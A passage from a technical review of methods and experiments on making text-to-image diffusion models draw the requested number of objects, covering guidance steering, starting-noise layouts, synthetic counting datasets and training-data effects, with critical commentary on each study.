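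A better test would compare pictures with correct and incorrect counts, holding the kind of object and the requested number fixed. It would also try steering with a vector built from attractive and unattractive pictures that all had correct counts. If that vector improved counting just as much, CountSteer's vector would reflect general image quality. Boo and colleagues report no such control, so their results don't establish that the model has an internal signal specific to miscounting.

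### ATHENA amplifies the number word

ATHENA works directly with the number in the prompt. At each steered step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the original prompt and once with a control prompt that differs only in its number. If ε is the first prediction and ε̂ the second, the sampler uses

ε̃ = ε + γ(ε − ε̂)

where γ sets the strength. Suppose the original prompt is "a photo of six apples" and the control prompt is "a photo of apples". If the predictions for one value in the grid are 0.14 and 0.13 and γ is 4, the new value is 0.14 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.18. ATHENA then rescales the whole prediction to its original length, so that the steering changes its direction but not its size.

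The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the whole prompt. In ATHENA, both prompts mention a photo of apples, so subtracting one prediction from the other leaves mostly the effect of "six".

Sepehri and colleagues built three versions:

- **ATHENA-Static** removes the number from the control prompt and steers the first ten steps. It never checks the count.
- **ATHENA-Feedback** first runs the model without steering for 20 steps, or 30 with SDXL. It decodes an estimate of the finished picture, and Grounding DINO counts the objects. If it finds eight apples instead of six, the program starts again from the same noise with "a photo of eight apples" as the control prompt, which pushes the picture away from eight and toward six.
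- **ATHENA-Adaptive** checks the count again after this correction. If the picture still has too many apples but no more than before, it doubles γ. If the correction has overshot to five, or has made the surplus worse, it halves γ. It then steers once more from the same noise and finishes the picture without another check.

With FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5 Large, the feedback and adaptive versions steer only the first five steps and check the effect at step 20, because earlier estimates of the picture are too noisy for a detector.

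Sepehri and colleagues tested requests for two to ten objects on three models. They chose the settings on CoCoCount, so the other two prompt sets are fairer tests. CoCoCount-E has 648 prompts, made by combining each of 72 CoCoCount prompts with every number from two to ten. The ATHENA dataset has 360 harder prompts, such as "eight sneakers at the edge of a pond" and "five jars beside a river with a person". The table gives exact accuracy.

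| Model and prompts | No steering | Static | Feedback | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, CoCoCount-E | 46.5% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, ATHENA dataset | 39.4% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| SD3.5 Large, CoCoCount-E | 44.8% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| SD3.5 Large, ATHENA dataset | 38.9% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 56.1% |
| SDXL, CoCoCount-E | 26.5% | 31.8% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| SDXL, ATHENA dataset | 19.7% | 27.5% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

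The static version is the most informative about the number word because it raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points in every row without a detector or a second attempt. For requests up to ten, the difference that the number makes to the predicted noise must therefore point at least roughly toward the right count, and some errors arise because that difference is too small. CountCluster's results could not show this because a program supplied the number in that method.

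The adaptive version is more accurate but harder to evaluate. Sepehri and colleagues name no counter other than Grounding DINO, so the same detector probably guided the corrections and scored the results. If so, any pictures it wrongly counted as correct would inflate the measured accuracy, as happened with CLIP-Count in the tests by Zafar and colleagues.

The adaptive version also uses more computing time. With SDXL on the ATHENA dataset, it took 21.2 seconds per picture, enough time to make two pictures without steering at 9.4 seconds each. If each of those two had an independent 19.7% chance of being right, at least one would be right 35.5% of the time, slightly more than the adaptive version's 34.7%. The actual figure would be lower, because some prompts are harder than others, which makes a second attempt less useful, and a detector would sometimes choose the wrong picture. Still, Sepehri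 and colleagues did not run this comparison, and in Yoo and colleagues' tests of D2D, searching over fresh attempts gave most of the improvement.

With the two larger models, the adaptive version took about 60% longer than ordinary generation, and the static version about 20% longer. CountGen, which works only with SDXL, was right 29.4% of the time on the ATHENA dataset and took 55.7 seconds. It needed 47.5 GB of memory, compared with 11.9 GB for the adaptive version.

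### Different points of intervention, the same limit of ten

| Method | What it changes | Steps it steers | Requested counts tested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountCluster | The noisy grid, to reshape the noun's attention map | First 10 | 2–10 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL |
| CountSteer | The queries in cross-attention | First 10 | 1–4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| ATHENA | The predicted noise | First 5 or 10 | 2–10 | SDXL, SD3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev |

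No one has tested all three on the same prompts, but CountCluster and ATHENA can be roughly compared because both were tested alongside plain SDXL and CountGen on simple requests for two to ten objects. In the CountCluster tests by Lee and colleagues, accuracy was 27% for SDXL, 45% for CountGen and 63% for CountCluster. On CoCoCount-E, it was 27% for SDXL, 42% for CountGen and 46% for ATHENA-Adaptive. CountCluster looks more accurate with SDXL and simple scenes, although the prompts and probably the detectors differed. Both methods slightly more than doubled the time per picture.

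ATHENA applies to more models than CountCluster. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works the same way with a U-Net and a diffusion transformer. CountCluster needs a clear attention map for the noun, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on U-Nets.

Neither CountCluster nor ATHENA has been shown to work at high counts, where models least often produce the exact number requested. Sepehri and colleagues tested no higher than ten because accuracy dropped too far beyond it. For twenty objects, CountCluster would have to fit twenty separate peaks into the same small map, with centres allowed to lie as little as 1.6 positions apart on a grid 32 wide. ATHENA strengthens the number word, which helps only if the word already shifts the object count in the right direction. When Yue and Vance amplified the number word in SD3.5-M, requests for twenty-five still gave no more objects than requests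 for twelve.

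## The starting noise as an explanation, 2025 to 2026

When Lee and colleagues asked SDXL for four lemons from three different seeds, only one seed produced four. Since a new seed can change the count, the starting noise might be a main cause of wrong counts and not just a source of variety. Yoo and colleagues made D2D adjust the noise for a related reason. They saw signs that it carries structure that different models interpret similarly. Zhao and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the noise influences the count more than the number word does.

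### Some seeds count better than others

Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts for four objects of one kind against one background, using every combination of eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds. They ran all 64 prompts with each of eight seeds and averaged the noun's attention maps for each seed. Each seed tended to put objects in its own part of the picture, whatever the object or background.

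Some of these arrangements leave more room for separate objects than others. With prompts for two objects, seed 50 usually placed them side by side near the centre, and 14 of 16 pictures were right. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into small areas, and only 3 of 16 were right. Li and colleagues chose these two seeds as illustrations, but they also found differences between seeds in a larger test, with 480 pictures of four objects from each of five seeds. The best seed was right 41% of the time and the other four 28–32%. Chance would produce a spread this large about once in 8,000 tries. With new kinds of object, the best seed was right 38% of the time and the worst 18%.

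A seed's advantage therefore carries over to objects it was not chosen for. But even with the best seed, the model generated the wrong number more than half the time, so the noise can't be the only problem.

To find reliable seeds, Li and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures from 100 seeds and requested counts from two to six, 60 for each combination. They counted the objects with CogVLM2, a model that answers questions about pictures, and kept the three best seeds for each requested count. They then generated new pictures from those seeds. Separately, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,400 pictures it had made from them, so that it would produce the requested number more often from any seed. In some versions of the fine-tuning they also corrected the captions, for example changing "four" to "five" if CogVLM2 found five objects.

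The table shows exact accuracy on 600 prompts with new objects and backgrounds, as counted by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models started from random seeds.

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, random seeds | 75% | 43% | 29% | 23% | 17% | 37.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, reliable seeds | 73% | 63% | 39% | 22% | 18% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned on pictures from random seeds | 71% | 56% | 39% | 22% | 22% | 41.8% |
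| Fine-tuned on pictures from reliable seeds | 86% | 63% | 33% | 33% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Random seeds, corrected captions | 82% | 63% | 43% | 34% | 24% | 49.2% |
| Reliable seeds, corrected captions | 87% | 65% | 38% | 38% | 30% | 51.3% |

Choosing the seed helped with three and four objects but hardly at all with two, five or six. Part of the reason may be that 60 pictures are too few to rank 100 seeds well. If a seed's true accuracy is 30%, its score on 60 pictures will typically be off by about six percentage points, so some of the top seeds probably ranked highly by chance.

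The fine-tuning results look better, but they are weaker evidence about noise. Reliable seeds produce more pictures that match their captions, and correcting the captions of pictures from random seeds worked just as well (49.2% against 48.5%). Li and colleagues argue that good arrangements help separately, because reliable seeds with corrected captions did best. That advantage is only 2.1 points on 600 pictures and could easily be chance.

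The benefit extended a little beyond the training range. On requests for seven or eight objects, the best fine-tuned model was right 17% of the time, compared with 9% for the original. *IMAGHarmony* (2025) describes a similar way to select starting noise for editing pictures of several objects.

### Deriving a layout from the noise

Using only a few seeds limits the variety of the pictures. In *Be Decisive*, Dahary, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead accept any starting noise, predict where the model would put objects, and adjust that layout to fit the prompt. Their earlier method, Bounded Attention, needed a layout that happened to suit the seed, whereas one predicted from the noise should already suit it.

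The prediction comes from a small network attached to SDXL's attention layers. For each position on a 64 × 64 map, it produces ten numbers, and positions that will end up in the same object receive similar numbers. Dahary and colleagues trained it on about 1,500 SDXL pictures that a segmentation program had divided into objects. They kept pictures that did not match their prompts so that the network would predict what SDXL is going to draw rather than what the prompt asks for.

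Suppose the prompt asks for a parrot and two doves. After each denoising step, the program clusters the map into four regions, one for each bird and one for the background, and uses them as attention masks for the next step. It also adjusts the noisy grid with a loss that discourages two kinds of failure:

- **Several objects in one region.** The numbers within a region may differ so much that three doves start to form where there should be one. The loss penalizes this variation.
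- **Drifting borders.** If the border between two regions moves from step to step, one bird can pick up features of another. In one picture, a dove grew a parrot's tail. The loss rewards borders that stay where they were.

On 200 T2I-CompBench prompts, each with one kind of object, the method had an object-count F1 score of 0.837, compared with 0.772 for CountGen. People comparing pictures from the two methods chose the new method's an estimated 53% of the time. The figure was 87% against Bounded Attention with boxes from a language model, but the prompts in that comparison listed three or four different animals rather than several of one kind.

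These results suggest that models draw a layout more easily when it is close to the one they would have produced anyway. As in CountCluster, though, a program takes the number from the prompt. Dahary and colleagues also expect the training data to limit the results, since a model trained on few pictures of many separate objects may have no good arrangement to adjust.

### Two datasets with known counts

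Zhao and colleagues tested whether more data and larger models would be enough to correct the number of objects in generated images. They built two datasets for the test because the captions of ordinary photographs often give the wrong number.

The larger dataset is GrayCount250. FLUX.1-dev drew single animals, foods, flowers and other objects as black line art on a grey background. A program cut out the drawings, and people selected the best 250. For each picture, another program pasted copies of one drawing at random, without overlap, onto a 512 × 512 canvas, using smaller copies when there were more of them. Each picture has 1 to 50 objects and a correct caption.

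For testing, Zhao and colleagues kept rabbits out of the training pictures and generated ten pictures for each requested count. They counted the objects with CountGD, which is almost perfectly accurate on clean drawings like these.

NaturalCount6 has more realistic scenes, such as five wallets on a display table in a shop. It covers only two to six objects, because larger numbers are hard to verify in cluttered images. SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX generated the images, and Zhao and colleagues kept those in which CountGD counted the requested number of objects. That left 17,509 training images of 16 kinds of object, with another eight kinds reserved for testing.

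### More data and larger models

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 to 500,000 GrayCount250 pictures. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Exact accuracy stayed below 23% for every model and every amount of data, even on the training prompts. The table gives the mean absolute error on the held-out rabbits.

| Training pictures | SD3.5-M, 2.5 billion parameters | SD3.5 Large, 8 billion | FLUX.1-dev, 12 billion |
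|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.88 | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| 5,000 | 4.38 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| 50,000 | 4.67 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| 100,000 | 4.68 | 5.21 | 4.05 |
| 500,000 | 4.80 | 5.23 | 4.53 |

The first 1,000 pictures removed most of the error, and the next 499,000 brought no consistent improvement. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from how diffusion models work, not from a shortage of data.

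The experiment is a weaker test of scale than it appears. Training ran for up to 10,000 steps with 64 pictures per step, or 640,000 pictures in all. That is enough to go through a set of 1,000 pictures 640 times, but a set of 500,000 little more than once. Zhao and colleagues compared the models at their best points, 3,000 steps for SD3.5-M and 6,000 for SD3.5 Large, before either could have gone through all 500,000 pictures once. The three models also differ in more than size, and all of them had already learned to draw from ordinary pictures. The results show that this kind of fine-tuning stops helping early, but they do not show what a model might learn if it trained on accurate counts from the start.

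Another result from the same work makes an unavoidable limit look less likely. In a second version of the dataset, a program filled a 7 × 7 grid from the top left, so the number of objects determined their positions. Compared with random arrangements, exact accuracy rose from 18% to 41% for SD3.5-M, from 19% to 53% for SD3.5 Large and from 20% to 36% for FLUX.1-dev. The average error fell to about one object. These models started from ordinary noise and received the number only through the prompt, so they could evidently connect number words with large counts when each number always went with the same arrangement. With random arrangements, "thirty" gives no information about where any particular object should go.

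### Using the model as a classifier

A model might recognize a number of objects even if it can't draw that many. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 pasted pictures of rabbits, added noise, and had FLUX.1-dev predict that noise under 50 prompts, from "A photo of 1 rabbits" to "A photo of 50 rabbits". They took the prompt with the smallest training loss as the model's answer. If the model can recognize thirty rabbits, the prompt for thirty should help it most in separating a picture of thirty rabbits from the added noise.

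A full comparison would have taken too long, so the program tested all 50 prompts at 50 noise levels, kept the best 20, and compared those again at 200 noise levels. The original FLUX was right 2.5% of the time and the version fine-tuned on 5,000 pictures was right 3.3% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. The original model's answers tended to cluster around 14 for smaller groups and 30 for larger ones, as if it distinguished only "few" from "many". Fine-tuning made the answers more precise mainly for numbers below ten.

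Zhao and colleagues also report that the more careful second round improved the average rank of the right answer from about 20 to about 10. This means little because only 20 candidates remained, and ordering them randomly would give an average rank of 10.5.

The test probably underestimates the models. The fine-tuned FLUX drew the right number of rabbits in 20% of its own pictures, far more often than it identified the number in pictures it had not generated. The loss covers the whole picture, so the small part that depends on the number may be lost among other differences, whereas guidance amplifies the prompt's effect during generation. Yue and Vance found clearer evidence that the loss reflects number when they compared only two prompts at a time on SD3.5-M's own pictures. At moderately high noise levels, the loss separated pictures of two objects from pictures of four almost perfectly,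 but it only partly separated twelve from twenty-five.

### One hundred noises and 3,000 prompts

Zhao and colleagues next compared the influence of the noise with that of the prompt. They used the FLUX.1-dev model fine-tuned on 5,000 GrayCount250 pictures to generate 300,000 pictures, one for each pairing of 100 samples of starting noise with 3,000 prompts. The prompts covered 50 requested counts, 30 kinds of object and two wordings.

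With prompts for 30 to 50 objects, most of the noise samples tended to produce a particular number of objects, whatever number was in the prompt. One tended to produce 23, for example, and another 40. About half of the pictures had counts clustered around such values. The same samples tended to produce much the same numbers in a model fine-tuned on 100,000 pictures.

The noise also determined where the objects went. Zhao and colleagues grouped the pictures from one noise sample by how many objects they contained, then located the typical positions in each group. Between one group and the next, such as 24 and 25 objects, most positions barely moved and a new one appeared. They conclude that the noise provides the possible positions and the prompt mainly determines what appears there.

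The evidence for fixed positions is strong, but the noise controls the number less completely than this account implies. The analysis of positions was possible only because one noise sample had produced pictures with many different counts. The average error also shows that the number word affects the count. If requests are spread evenly from 1 to 50, a model whose counts didn't depend on the request would have an average error of at least 12.5, the error from always drawing 25 objects. The fine-tuned FLUX had an average error of 4.3, so its pictures must have followed the prompt at least roughly. Requests for fewer than ten objects came out exactly right 78% of the time.

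When the requested number is large, the noise does seem to affect the count more than the prompt does. A model that always drew 40 objects would have an average error of about 5 on requests for 30 to 50, and the fine-tuned FLUX did worse, at 7.6. This is the same range in which Zhao and colleagues showed the preferred numbers. The number word leads the model to draw many objects, but apparently has little effect on whether it draws 32 or 45.

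Fine-tuning may have made the model more dependent on noise. The noisy pictures used in training usually keep faint traces of the objects. In GrayCount250 the positions are random, so the model can learn where the objects are only from these traces. The number in the caption adds little once the traces are visible. When the model later starts from pure noise, it may treat chance patterns as traces of objects and draw something at each of them. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that training strengthens the dependence because a layout is easier to get from the noise than from the text. Yue and Vance later found that in SD3.5-M without such fine-tuning, the same starting noise preserves the layout but not the number of objects in a large crowd.

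If the noise makes the model rely less on the number word, weakening the noise's influence during training should help. Zhao and colleagues tried giving every picture in a batch the same noise, so that only the captions could account for the differences between the pictures. This raised exact accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Spending more of the training on the early denoising steps, when the layout forms, raised exact accuracy from 20% to 25%. Changing the guidance scale during generation made almost no difference.

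### Writing the count into the noise

Zhao and colleagues had much more success when they used the noise to carry the count. For a request for N objects, a program marks N boxes in the starting noise. They tried three kinds of mark:

- **Uniform scaling** multiplies the random values inside each box by 0.1, which leaves N quiet patches with sharp edges.
- **Fixed noise** fills every box with the same random pattern.
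- **Gaussian noise** adds a smooth bump at the centre of each box.

The formula for the Gaussian version is

z(x) = ε(x) + Σⱼ w · exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ²)

where ε(x) is the ordinary noise at position x, μⱼ is the centre of box j, w is the height of the bump, and σⱼ is its width, set in proportion to the size of the box. Zhao and colleagues used w = 0.3 and a width of 0.8 times the box size. A bump of 0.3 is small compared with the random values, which have a standard deviation of 1. But it pushes many neighbouring cells in the same direction. Over a patch of 8 × 8 cells, the random values average out to about ±0.125, so a network that looks at the whole patch can find the bump.

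They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on the 5,000 pictures again, once with each kind of marked noise, which taught the model what the marks mean. For comparison, they also used ordinary noise with a longer prompt that described every object separately.

| Method | Exact, 1–10 | Exact, 10–20 | Exact, 20–30 | Exact, above 30 | Exact, all | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 77.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 20.0% | 4.30 |
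| Prompt listing every object | 83.3% | 30.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 25.8% | 3.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 86.7% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.4% | 39.2% | 1.54 |
| Fixed noise | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.6% | 63.8% | 81.0% | 0.32 |
| Uniform scaling | 87.8% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 75.0% | 85.3% | 0.19 |

With uniform scaling, 99.5% of the pictures were within two objects of the requested number. The Gaussian version may do badly with large numbers because its bumps are wide. Two equal bumps merge into one peak if their centres are less than 2σ apart. Here 2σ is 1.6 times the box size, and objects in a crowd are often closer than that.

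The approach also worked on realistic scenes, though there was less room for improvement. On NaturalCount6, exact accuracy was 74.8% after fine-tuning with ordinary noise, 85.0% with uniform scaling and 86.3% with Gaussian noise. Most of the benefit came at the higher counts. For five objects, accuracy rose from 57% to 78% with uniform scaling and to 73% with Gaussian noise.

In another test with up to 100 objects, uniform scaling produced exactly the requested number 54% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary noise. For requests of 90 to 100 objects, it was exact only 12% of the time, but 43% of those pictures were within two of the requested number.

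The improvement confirms that a model can learn to follow a layout in its starting noise, even a crowded one. Zhao and colleagues take it as confirmation that noise dominates the count, but the program that marked the boxes had already done the counting. Count-aware noise is therefore a layout method that marks the boxes in the noise instead of listing them. The 85.3% for count-aware noise measures how reliably the model fills marked places, and the 20.0% for ordinary noise measures how well it gets the number from the prompt.

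A more direct comparison would have the noise and the text call for different numbers, for example by marking twelve boxes in the noise and asking for twenty rabbits in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report no such test. They do test a prompt that lists every object, but this is less convincing. They take its small gain as evidence that text has little control over the arrangement, but the gain may also be small because a list of thirty descriptions is much longer and more unusual than an ordinary prompt. The grid experiment shows that a plain number word can control the arrangement much better after suitable training.

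Marked noise can also make the pictures look worse. The fixed and uniform versions, which give the most accurate counts, produced less natural objects than the Gaussian version. When people compared 500 pairs of pictures, they preferred the Gaussian version to ordinary noise in 30% of cases and ordinary noise in 23%, with the rest tied. This suggests that the Gaussian version, which has 39% exact accuracy, doesn't harm picture quality, but the comparison didn't cover the version with 85%.

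### From the noise to early attention

Zhao and colleagues show that the noise affects the layout, but not which part of the network passes that influence on. In *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that early cross-attention is the key mechanism that carries structure in the noise into the later denoising steps. They call this effect the "Noise-Induced Layout Prior". Their remedy changes both the noise and the attention and requires no training.

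Yue and Vance ran the released code on SDXL and describe how it works:

1. SDXL draws a first picture, and Grounding DINO counts the objects. If the number is right, the program keeps the picture.
2. Otherwise, the program averages the noun's cross-attention map over the first 20 of 50 steps and divides its bright areas into as many clusters as the prompt requests.
3. It rearranges the starting noise around these clusters.
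4. SDXL draws the picture again from the new noise. During the first 20 steps, an attention loss adjusts the noisy grid to keep the layout in place.

The method combines CountGen's idea of planning a new layout from a first attempt with CountCluster's idea of giving each object its own region of the noun's attention map. Unlike the count-aware noise of Zhao and colleagues, it works with a model that has not been trained to interpret marks in the noise.

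Gu and colleagues report more accurate counts and better image quality than earlier methods, for prompts with one kind of object and with several. In Yue and Vance's independent test, which covered 64 kinds of object, the share of images with exactly the requested number rose from 16% to 42% on requests for four and eight objects. They scored the images with SAM 3, a different detector from the one that had guided the corrections, and Grounding DINO gave almost the same figures. Each image took about two minutes.

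This is good evidence that rearranging the noise and steering early attention together can improve accuracy on small counts, but weaker evidence that cross-attention carries the layout from the noise to the picture. As with CountCluster, the attention maps may only reflect a layout in the noisy grid, which self-attention or the convolutions could be preserving. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to keep the noise the same and block or scramble cross-attention in the early steps.

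For requests of 12 to 30 objects, which are outside the method's intended range, exact accuracy rose only from 1% to 7.5%. People counted the objects in 80 of these pictures and found the right number in 11%, compared with none of the first attempts. The typical picture had 11 objects for a request of 12 and 15 for a request of 16, but only 7.5 for 20, 5 for 25 and 7 for 30. The attention maps always had enough bright positions to form the requested number of clusters, so SDXL must have lost most of the objects after the program had planned a place for each one.

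## What training data and rewards can teach, 2025 to 2026

The most common explanation for wrong counts is that captions rarely state large numbers. Paiss and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Testolin and colleagues found the same shortage in two other collections of captions. The shortage could also help explain the influence of the starting noise, because if a model never learned what "thirteen" means, little besides the noise determines how many eggs it draws when asked for thirteen.

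Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, compared how often a number appears in image captions with how accurately a model generates that many objects. They searched LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, for captions containing the numbers one to ten, and examined a 5% sample. A language model removed prices, dates and names such as "iPhone 5", so that only numbers of physical things remained. They also gave SD3-Medium 830 prompts for each number and counted the objects in its images with a detector. The model tended to be more accurate for numbers that are more common in captions.

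This correlation rests on only ten numbers, and almost any difficulty that grows with the number of objects would produce it. Ten objects are rarer in captions than two, but they also merge more easily and are harder for the detector to count. Separating these causes requires training models on data in which the experimenter controls how often each number appears.

### Spheres from one to ten

Jeong and colleagues used MOSAIC, a program that renders simple scenes with known contents. Its counting scenes show one to ten identical, non-overlapping spheres from above. They trained two kinds of small model from scratch on 128 × 128 pixel images, a U-Net and a reduced version of SD3's transformer, each with about 90 million parameters.

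The models received the requested number as a one-hot vector instead of text. For seven spheres, this was a list of ten entries with a 1 in seventh place and 0 everywhere else. A small encoder, trained together with the image model, turned this list into a vector for the attention layers. This design rules out a pretrained text encoder as the cause of any failure, but the input also doesn't encode that seven lies between six and eight.

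A separate network counted the spheres in 50 generated pictures for each requested number. It had counted correctly in 99.97% of test pictures, so counting errors hardly affect these results.

Accuracy did not simply rise with the amount of data:

- **2,000 pictures.** The models drew the right number almost every time, but nearly all their pictures were copies of training pictures. Jeong and colleagues called a picture memorized if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.
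- **10,000 and 50,000 pictures.** Accuracy dropped sharply. There were now too many pictures to memorize, but too few for the models to learn how to make new arrangements with the right number. With 10,000 pictures, even the best version of the U-Net drew ten spheres correctly only 44% of the time, though it never failed with one.
- **100,000 pictures.** Accuracy recovered to about 96%, with almost no memorized pictures. Nine and ten remained slightly harder than the rest.

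Models with 40 million and 200 million parameters followed the same pattern. The transformer coped better than the U-Net with limited data.

The number of possible arrangements helps explain why counting needs so many pictures. If the floor had only 100 places for a sphere, one sphere could lie in 100 ways and ten spheres in about 17 trillion. A few thousand pictures can show one sphere in every place many times, but only a tiny fraction of the arrangements of ten. Jeong and colleagues found support for this in two other tasks, colouring objects and placing one object at a given angle from another. With two objects in the scene, accuracy stayed above 90% at every data size. With up to ten objects, it fell at 10,000 pictures, but less than it did for counting.

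### How much the imbalance matters

Jeong and colleagues trained each model on two versions of the data. The even version had the same number of pictures for each object count, while the skewed version, modelled on LAION-2B, had more pictures for small counts. The largest skewed set had 22,550 pictures of one sphere and 3,000 of ten.

Models trained on intermediate-sized sets counted badly with both even and skewed data, though somewhat worse with skewed data, and accuracy recovered at 100,000 pictures with both. The even set of 50,000 had 5,000 pictures of ten spheres, and the models still counted badly. The skewed set of 100,000 had fewer pictures of ten, yet overall accuracy recovered. Pictures of other numbers of spheres therefore seem to help too, perhaps by teaching the model to keep spheres separate.

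MOSAIC shows that moderate imbalance is a minor problem once there is enough data, but caption frequency could still cause counting errors in real models, because web captions are far more imbalanced. In MOSAIC, pictures of two spheres were six times as common as pictures of ten. In the captions that Paiss and colleagues filtered, "two" was about a thousand times as common as "ten". At that ratio, a set of 100,000 pictures might contain only a few dozen examples of ten.

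### Lower loss, worse counts

When trained on 10,000 pictures, the U-Net counted best after about 2,000 steps and then got worse until training ended at 20,000. Accuracy fell first for the largest numbers, and a growing share of the errors were pictures with too few objects. The pictures stayed sharp and varied throughout. The training loss also fell smoothly, so the decline in counting could not be detected from the loss alone.

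Part of this is ordinary overfitting. The loss on held-out images rose for every training set size except 100,000. But the models lost the ability to produce the right number of spheres while still reproducing their appearance, which Jeong and colleagues call selective overfitting. A likely reason is that the requested number does little to help the model remove noise once traces of the spheres are visible.

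The encoder's vectors for different numbers also lay close together after training on 10,000 pictures, but stayed apart after training on 100,000. Jeong and colleagues tried adding losses that rewarded distinct vectors, and in another run they used a frozen encoder that already had distinct vectors for the ten numbers, but accuracy still collapsed. In a further test with a frozen CLIP text encoder and ordinary prompts, accuracy at 10,000 pictures improved only slightly. Distinct number vectors are therefore not enough if the image network does not learn to use them.

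Restricting the arrangement worked much better. In the grid version of MOSAIC, ten sectors surround the centre of the scene. One sphere always goes in the first sector, two go in the first and second, and so on, with a little freedom of position inside each sector. Accuracy rose substantially at every data size. The effect held for a larger model that drew cars on textured backgrounds from text prompts:

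| Training pictures | Cars placed at random | Cars placed in sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 99.8% |

The grid simplifies the task because the network can decide what goes in each sector without looking at the others. The seventh sector, for example, holds a car whenever the request is for seven or more. The network can therefore apply the number locally, much like a colour. The 7 × 7 grid that Zhao and colleagues filled from the top left probably helped for the same reason.

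### Colours and counts that never appeared together

A model that has learned what "seven" means should be able to draw seven red spheres after training on images of seven blue ones and three red ones. Jeong and colleagues tested this with all 100 pairs of ten colours and ten numbers. They left 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the pairs out of the training data, but kept every colour and every number in it. They counted a picture as correct only if both its colour and its number were right.

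Accuracy on pairs left out of training fell as more pairs were left out. More training pictures raised accuracy but did not remove this decline. The models found counting harder than recombining the colours of two objects, but easier than combining colours with angles.

When half of the number-colour pairs were missing from the training data, the models' wrong counts were usually off by only one sphere. The models had therefore learned something about number that carried over to new colours, since otherwise they would have missed by more. Difficulty with recombination explains only part of the shortfall, because counting was less accurate than the other tasks even for pairs that the models had seen.

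The evidence is weak for Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion models have a fundamental limitation here. Their models were small and were trained on at most 100,000 pictures, and performance on missing pairs was still improving as the data grew. The sector layout moderately improved counting, but when about half of the pairs were missing, the models got the colours wrong more often, which cancelled much of the benefit.

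### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3

Training a full-sized model from scratch was impractical, so Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned SD3-Medium with LoRA. They used 1,500 captioned pictures from SPEC, a benchmark with realistic scenes, and tested the model on the same prompts. In a parallel run, they trained it on captions about position, such as "the donut is above the teddy bear".

The loss fell in both runs. Accuracy on positions kept improving, while accuracy on counts got worse. Changing the learning rate and the size of the LoRA matrices made no difference. This pattern resembles what happened with 10,000 spheres, though the resemblance may be superficial. In MOSAIC, a set of about this size was small enough to memorize, and the counts were correct.

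Other fine-tuning experiments had better results. Li and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 2.1 more accurate by training it on its own pictures, possibly because it didn't have to learn a new style along with the number. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on the realistic scenes of NaturalCount6, exact accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 74.8%. It rose from 44% to 61% for six objects but fell from 88% to 81% for three. Training on a few thousand correct captions can therefore help, hurt or do very little.

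### Why did 100,000 pictures help when 500,000 did not?

More data eventually produced accurate counts in MOSAIC, but going from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures brought no consistent improvement in Zhao and colleagues' scaling test. Both groups used clean synthetic pictures with correct numbers, but their experiments differ in almost every other respect, so the results may not contradict each other.

| | MOSAIC | Scaling test of Zhao and colleagues |
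|---|---|---|
| Requested counts | 1–10 | 1–50 |
| Objects | Identical spheres | Up to 250 kinds of line drawing |
| How the number enters | One-hot vector | Text prompt |
| Training | Image model trained from scratch | LoRA on pretrained models |
| Parameters | About 90 million | 2.5 to 12 billion |
| Different pictures per number, largest set | 10,000 on average | 10,000 |
| Pictures processed in training | About 41 million | Up to 640,000 |
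| Objects in the test | The same spheres | Rabbits, absent from training |

The largest training sets in the two experiments had equally many pictures per object count, but MOSAIC's training went through its set about 400 times, while Zhao and colleagues' went through theirs only about once. A model that needs many passes to learn exact counts would have succeeded in MOSAIC's experiment and failed in Zhao and colleagues'.

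Too few passes over the data can't fully explain the errors, because Zhao and colleagues' models stayed inaccurate even with a set of 1,000 pictures, which training could go through hundreds of times. LoRA may have too little capacity to memorize the pictures, or large numbers may be hard to learn however often the model sees them. The size of the requested number clearly matters, because the fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev was usually right for requests below ten. Even in that range, extra data did not help: the model's average error was 0.23 objects after training on 5,000 pictures and 0.27 after training on 500,000.

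No published experiment separates these possibilities. Training a MOSAIC model on one to fifty spheres would show whether the recovery depends on the short range of counts. Training all the weights of SD3.5-M on Zhao and colleagues' largest set, for hundreds of passes, would show whether pretraining or LoRA kept the model from learning to count. So far, MOSAIC contradicts the claim that diffusion models cannot learn to count from more data, but only for up to ten simple objects.

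### Rewarding the right count

Captions affect the count only indirectly, through the prediction of noise, while reward training scores the count directly. The model generates images, a program counts the objects in each one, and training makes the higher-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO, introduced in 2025, applies this method to rectified-flow models such as SD3.5-M.

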